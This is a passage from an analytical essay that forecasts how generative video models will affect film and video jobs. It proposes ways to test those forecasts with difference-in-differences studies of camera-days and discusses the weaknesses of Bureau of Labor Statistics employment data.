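The outcome depends on whether customers can change one detail of a generated clip without spoiling the rest. Once they can, makers lose one of their main advantages. If established makers still win more than 80% of orders two years later, the Mihuashi precedent fits better, and if they win fewer than 50%, the stock photography precedent does.

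### 4. Producers and directors will take over execution work

Graphic designers took over typesetting, and television reporters took over filming. Producers, directors and marketing staff could similarly generate shots they now order from a crew or an effects company.

The table compares 39,270 producers and directors in film and sound recording with 47,160 editors and camera operators in the whole economy. Because the groups cover different industries, the level of the ratio means little, but a sharp rise would suggest that companies were keeping people who decide what to make and cutting those who carry out the decisions. Marketing staff who generate their own clips will not affect the ratio, so researchers would have to find them by looking for video tasks in marketing job ads.

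Evidence from programming offers some support. Raymond and Dillon found that companies with the AI assistant shifted hiring towards experienced workers and jobs that combined some coding with broader design responsibilities.

It is less clear whether pay will become more unequal among the people who take over this work. Bessen's theory predicts that it will if the tool is hard to learn, but the pay records for graphic designers and photographers show no lasting increase in inequality.

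Producers and directors in film and sound recording had a mean wage of $132,360 and a median of $104,350 in May 2025, a ratio of 1.27. A few very high earners raise the mean but hardly affect the median, so the ratio should grow if their pay rises faster than everyone else's. Bessen's theory would predict a rise to at least 1.35 by May 2029, while the more recent pay records suggest little change. The outcome depends on how long people need to learn to direct a video model well. A Chinese director needed only a day or two to learn AI production, so the chance of reaching 1.35 is about 40%.

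### 5. Filming of real people and events will hold up longer

Portrait studios kept far more of their jobs than photo labs, and Washington's cinema musicians were much less likely to lose their jobs where they played for live acts. A generated video cannot replace a film of a couple's wedding, and a sports club needs a recording of the actual match.

The best official measure is the share of camera operators' payroll jobs that are outside film, television and online media, which rose from 23% in 2011 to 38% in 2023. Many employers in this group, such as sports teams and news publishers, film real events. The measure is imperfect because the group also includes advertising agencies and other companies whose product videos a model could generate.

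Sports employers alone would be a purer measure, but the sample is too small. The Bureau of Labor Statistics estimated that they employed 420 camera operators in May 2021 and 620 in May 2023. *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2005* gives a standard error of 5.5% for its estimate of 22,530 jobs in the whole occupation. If that percentage grows in the usual way as a group shrinks, it would be about 33% for a group of 620, so the apparent growth could be chance.

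Politano found that every part of the digital arts industry was losing jobs in 2026 while in-person entertainment was growing. This fits the prediction, but streaming cuts and production abroad could have caused the same contrast. Clients also do not always need a professional to record a real event, as news photography shows.

### 6. Self-employment will replace some staff jobs

American photography shifted from staff jobs towards self-employment after digital cameras arrived. More video makers could also become self-employed, since one person with a generative model can now do work that once needed a company's crew and equipment.

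About 29% of camera operators and the same share of editors were self-employed in 2024, according to Beverly Boy Productions, a video company that republishes the bureau's figures. Those shares would rise if companies dismissed staff and the number of freelancers stayed the same, so the prediction also requires the number of self-employed people to grow.

In typesetting, by contrast, customers did the work themselves, which left little for freelancers to sell. If clients hire outside makers to generate video, self-employment should grow as it did in photography, but if they generate most videos themselves, both staff and freelance work should shrink. A survey of businesses that buy video could establish who operates the model, and therefore which outcome to expect.

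Evidence from other freelance work gives some reason for doubt. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025) describes research by Teutloff and colleagues, who found that demand for writing and translation fell most for short-term jobs, which many freelancers depend on.

According to Data USA, there were 81,044 camera operators and editors in 2022 and 90,697 in 2024, based on a census survey that includes freelancers. The margin of error on the difference is about as large as the increase. There is no 2026 count yet.

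### 7. Work will disappear faster than in most older cases

Sound film, the fastest of the older changes, displaced cinema musicians in about three years. AI video changed Chinese micro-dramas within months. *AI micro dramas turn China's entertainment industry on its head* (2026) describes AI dramas as nearly non-existent the year before.

The Hengdian forecast will prove correct only if the number of crews falls further. The town hosted 1,499 crews in the first five months of 2026, a pace of about 3,600 a year, although that period includes the weeks before Seedance 2.0's release. Subsidies for live-action dramas could keep the total above 2,400. Crew counts also understate lost work, because many shoots became shorter.

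Short advertisements are the most likely American example. Paid shooting days for them should fall by half by May 2030, five years after Veo 3's release (65% confidence). The baseline would have to come from payroll companies' records for the year to May 2025. A fall of less than a quarter would refute the prediction.

Past cases give conflicting timelines for films and television series. Studios could replace most filming within about three years of the first convincing long generated productions if the change is as fast as the switch to sound film, but it could take one or two decades if it is as slow as the move to desktop publishing. The pace depends on whether audiences will watch generated performers for two hours as readily as for two minutes.

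Even for micro-dramas, viewing has changed much less than production. *AI Made 94% of China's 550,000 Micro-Dramas This Year* (Xu, 2026) reports that AI dramas drew about 4% of "core plays" in the first quarter of 2026, though the original figures did not define that term. Around the Spring Festival, there were about 50 times as many AI titles as live-action titles, but the live-action titles drew 25 times as many plays in total.

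AI dramas earned more than 22 billion yuan in the first five months of 2026, according to Xinhua, or over 40% of the whole industry's projected revenue for that period. This revenue figure and the figure for plays can hardly both be right if revenue rises with plays, so any forecast about audiences must use the same definition throughout.

### Finding the effect of AI

Even if all seven predictions came true, AI would not necessarily be the cause. Axios (2026) attributes the loss of American film and sound jobs partly to company mergers, the end of the streaming boom and production abroad.

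Comparing whole industries cannot separate these causes from AI. *AI Skill Demand and Employment Stratification in Copyright-Intensive Information Industries* (Palmedo, Lutes and Safner, 2026) found that employment in film, publishing and broadcasting fell by 6.0% between late 2022 and late 2024, while it rose by 3.9% in other industries, a relative fall of about 9.5%. The two groups had followed similar trends before 2022, but the strikes and streaming cuts began around the time generative AI spread. The paper does not claim that AI caused the gap.

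A better difference-in-differences study would compare types of work that faced the same strikes and budget cuts but differed in their exposure to AI, such as different jobs within a company. *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (2025) compared newspapers' ads for writers and editors with their ads for other staff. Ads for writers and editors fell more slowly, so AI had probably not yet replaced much of their work. A similar study of studios could compare ads for storyboard artists with ads for production accountants.

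The actors' 2026 contract requires producers to show that a synthetic performer would bring "significant additional value", according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New Contract With Over 91% Approval*. If the contract protects jobs, paid actor-days per finished hour should fall less on the productions it covers than on others. Researchers could test this by comparing the two groups before and after the contract took effect on 1 July 2026.

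Producers can avoid the contract by filming abroad or hiring non-union actors, and those who plan to use synthetic performers have the most reason to do so. Researchers should therefore group companies by whether they were covered before July 2026, then follow all their productions.

Differences in when studios adopt video models can also help test these predictions. Raymond and Dillon relied on companies' existing software review schedules, which led some to adopt the coding assistant earlier than others. Studios' software contracts might similarly lead some to adopt video models before others.

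### A worked example: comparing video formats

A study of video formats would be especially useful because it could cover freelancers and small companies. It would count paid camera-days, where one camera-day is one camera operator working for one day.

1. **Choose the formats.** Select at least 20 kinds of commissioned video, from product advertisements to weddings. Leave out feature films and television series, which strikes and foreign tax incentives affect most.
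2. **Score them.** Ask experienced producers how well a particular model could replace filming in each format, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). They should do this before anyone looks at the employment results.
3. **Count the work.** Collect monthly camera-days from payroll companies and freelance platforms for two years before the model's release and three years after.
4. **Compare the changes.** Test whether work fell more in the formats with higher scores.

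These invented figures show the calculation for two formats:

| Format | Score | Camera-days a year before | Camera-days a year after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product advertisements | 1 | 10,000 | 6,000 | −40% |
| Weddings and conferences | 0 | 10,000 | 9,000 | −10% |

If advertisements had followed the same trend as events, they would have provided 9,000 camera-days. The estimated effect of AI is therefore a loss of 3,000 days, or a third of the expected total. The other 1,000 lost days match the decline in event filming and probably have another cause, such as a weak economy.

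With many formats, researchers would estimate the equation

ln(camera-days) = format effect + month effect + β × score × after

Here "after" is 0 before the model's release and 1 afterwards. The format effect accounts for some formats always using more camera-days, and the month effect removes changes common to all formats. In the example, β is ln(0.6) − ln(0.9), or about −0.41, which converts from logarithms to a fall of 33%.

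High-scoring and low-scoring formats should have followed similar trends before the release. Researchers should also repeat the calculation with a false release date and check that it shows no effect. They could also shuffle the scores randomly among formats, as Siddiq and Zhang did with job categories, to see how often chance produces an equally large result.

A stronger test uses the order in which models gained new abilities. Sora's clips were silent when it opened to the public in December 2024, and Veo 3 added speech in May 2025. Work on silent product shots should therefore have started to fall before work on scenes with dialogue. A recession or a strike would be unlikely to cause declines in that order.

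The study should measure camera-days instead of whether a production used AI. *Measured from the feed* (2026) points out that producers often add generated clips to filmed footage, so the shoot still takes place. Pay would also be a misleading measure. If advertising crews who lose work start filming weddings for less, wedding pay falls too, and the comparison understates the harm.

### Problems with the official data

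The employer survey will show job losses from AI more slowly than losses from production moving abroad. The Bureau of Labor Statistics combines six rounds of survey data from three years, then adjusts the totals to match each industry's current employment. The estimates therefore fall quickly when a whole industry shrinks, but take years to fully reflect a drop in camera operators if the industry stays the same size.

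Suppose studios replaced 30% of their camera operators with AI between May and November 2027 and hired the same number of other staff. The May 2028 estimate would fall by only about 10%, because two of its six rounds came after the change. The drop would reach about 20% in the May 2029 estimate and the full 30% in the May 2030 estimate, which the bureau would publish in 2031. Early releases could therefore greatly understate AI's effect.

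Sampling error also limits what the survey can show. With a standard error of 5.5%, two independent estimates can differ by about 15% through chance alone. Consecutive releases share some data, which makes them look steadier but also hides recent change. Only estimates at least three years apart use separate survey rounds.

New job categories could also distort a comparison. The official classification changed in 2000, 2010 and 2018, and the survey takes three years to fully adopt each new version, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Another revision could give AI video specialists their own category and remove them from the count of editors or animators. Researchers should combine the old and new categories before reporting a decline.

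The monthly count of industry jobs comes out sooner, but the bureau revises it. Film and sound employment was 337,400 in March 2026, down 13,300, or 3.8%, from the revised figure of 350,700 for March 2025, according to TheWrap's *Film and Sound Recording Industries Shed 1,100 Jobs in March* (2026). In December 2025, the bureau had put employment for November at 392,000, according to FRED's *All Employees, Motion Picture and Sound Recording Industries* (2025). Comparing that unrevised figure with the one for March 2026 gives an apparent loss of 54,600 jobs in four months. Anyone testing a prediction should download the whole series again instead of combining figures from old news reports.

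The household survey is noisy for small groups, so a test should not rest on a single month like October 2026, when unemployment among film and sound workers reached 19.3%. Annual averages are more reliable, although the 2025 average covers only 11 months because a government shutdown prevented data collection in October 2025.

Future strikes could also distort the results. Hollywood's main crew contract expires on 31 July 2027. According to Media City Groove, the actors' contract runs until 30 June 2030, just after the deadline for the advertising forecast. Studios may rush or postpone productions before either date, even if nobody strikes. If there is a strike, researchers should compare years of normal production before and after it, and publish the results with and without the strike months.
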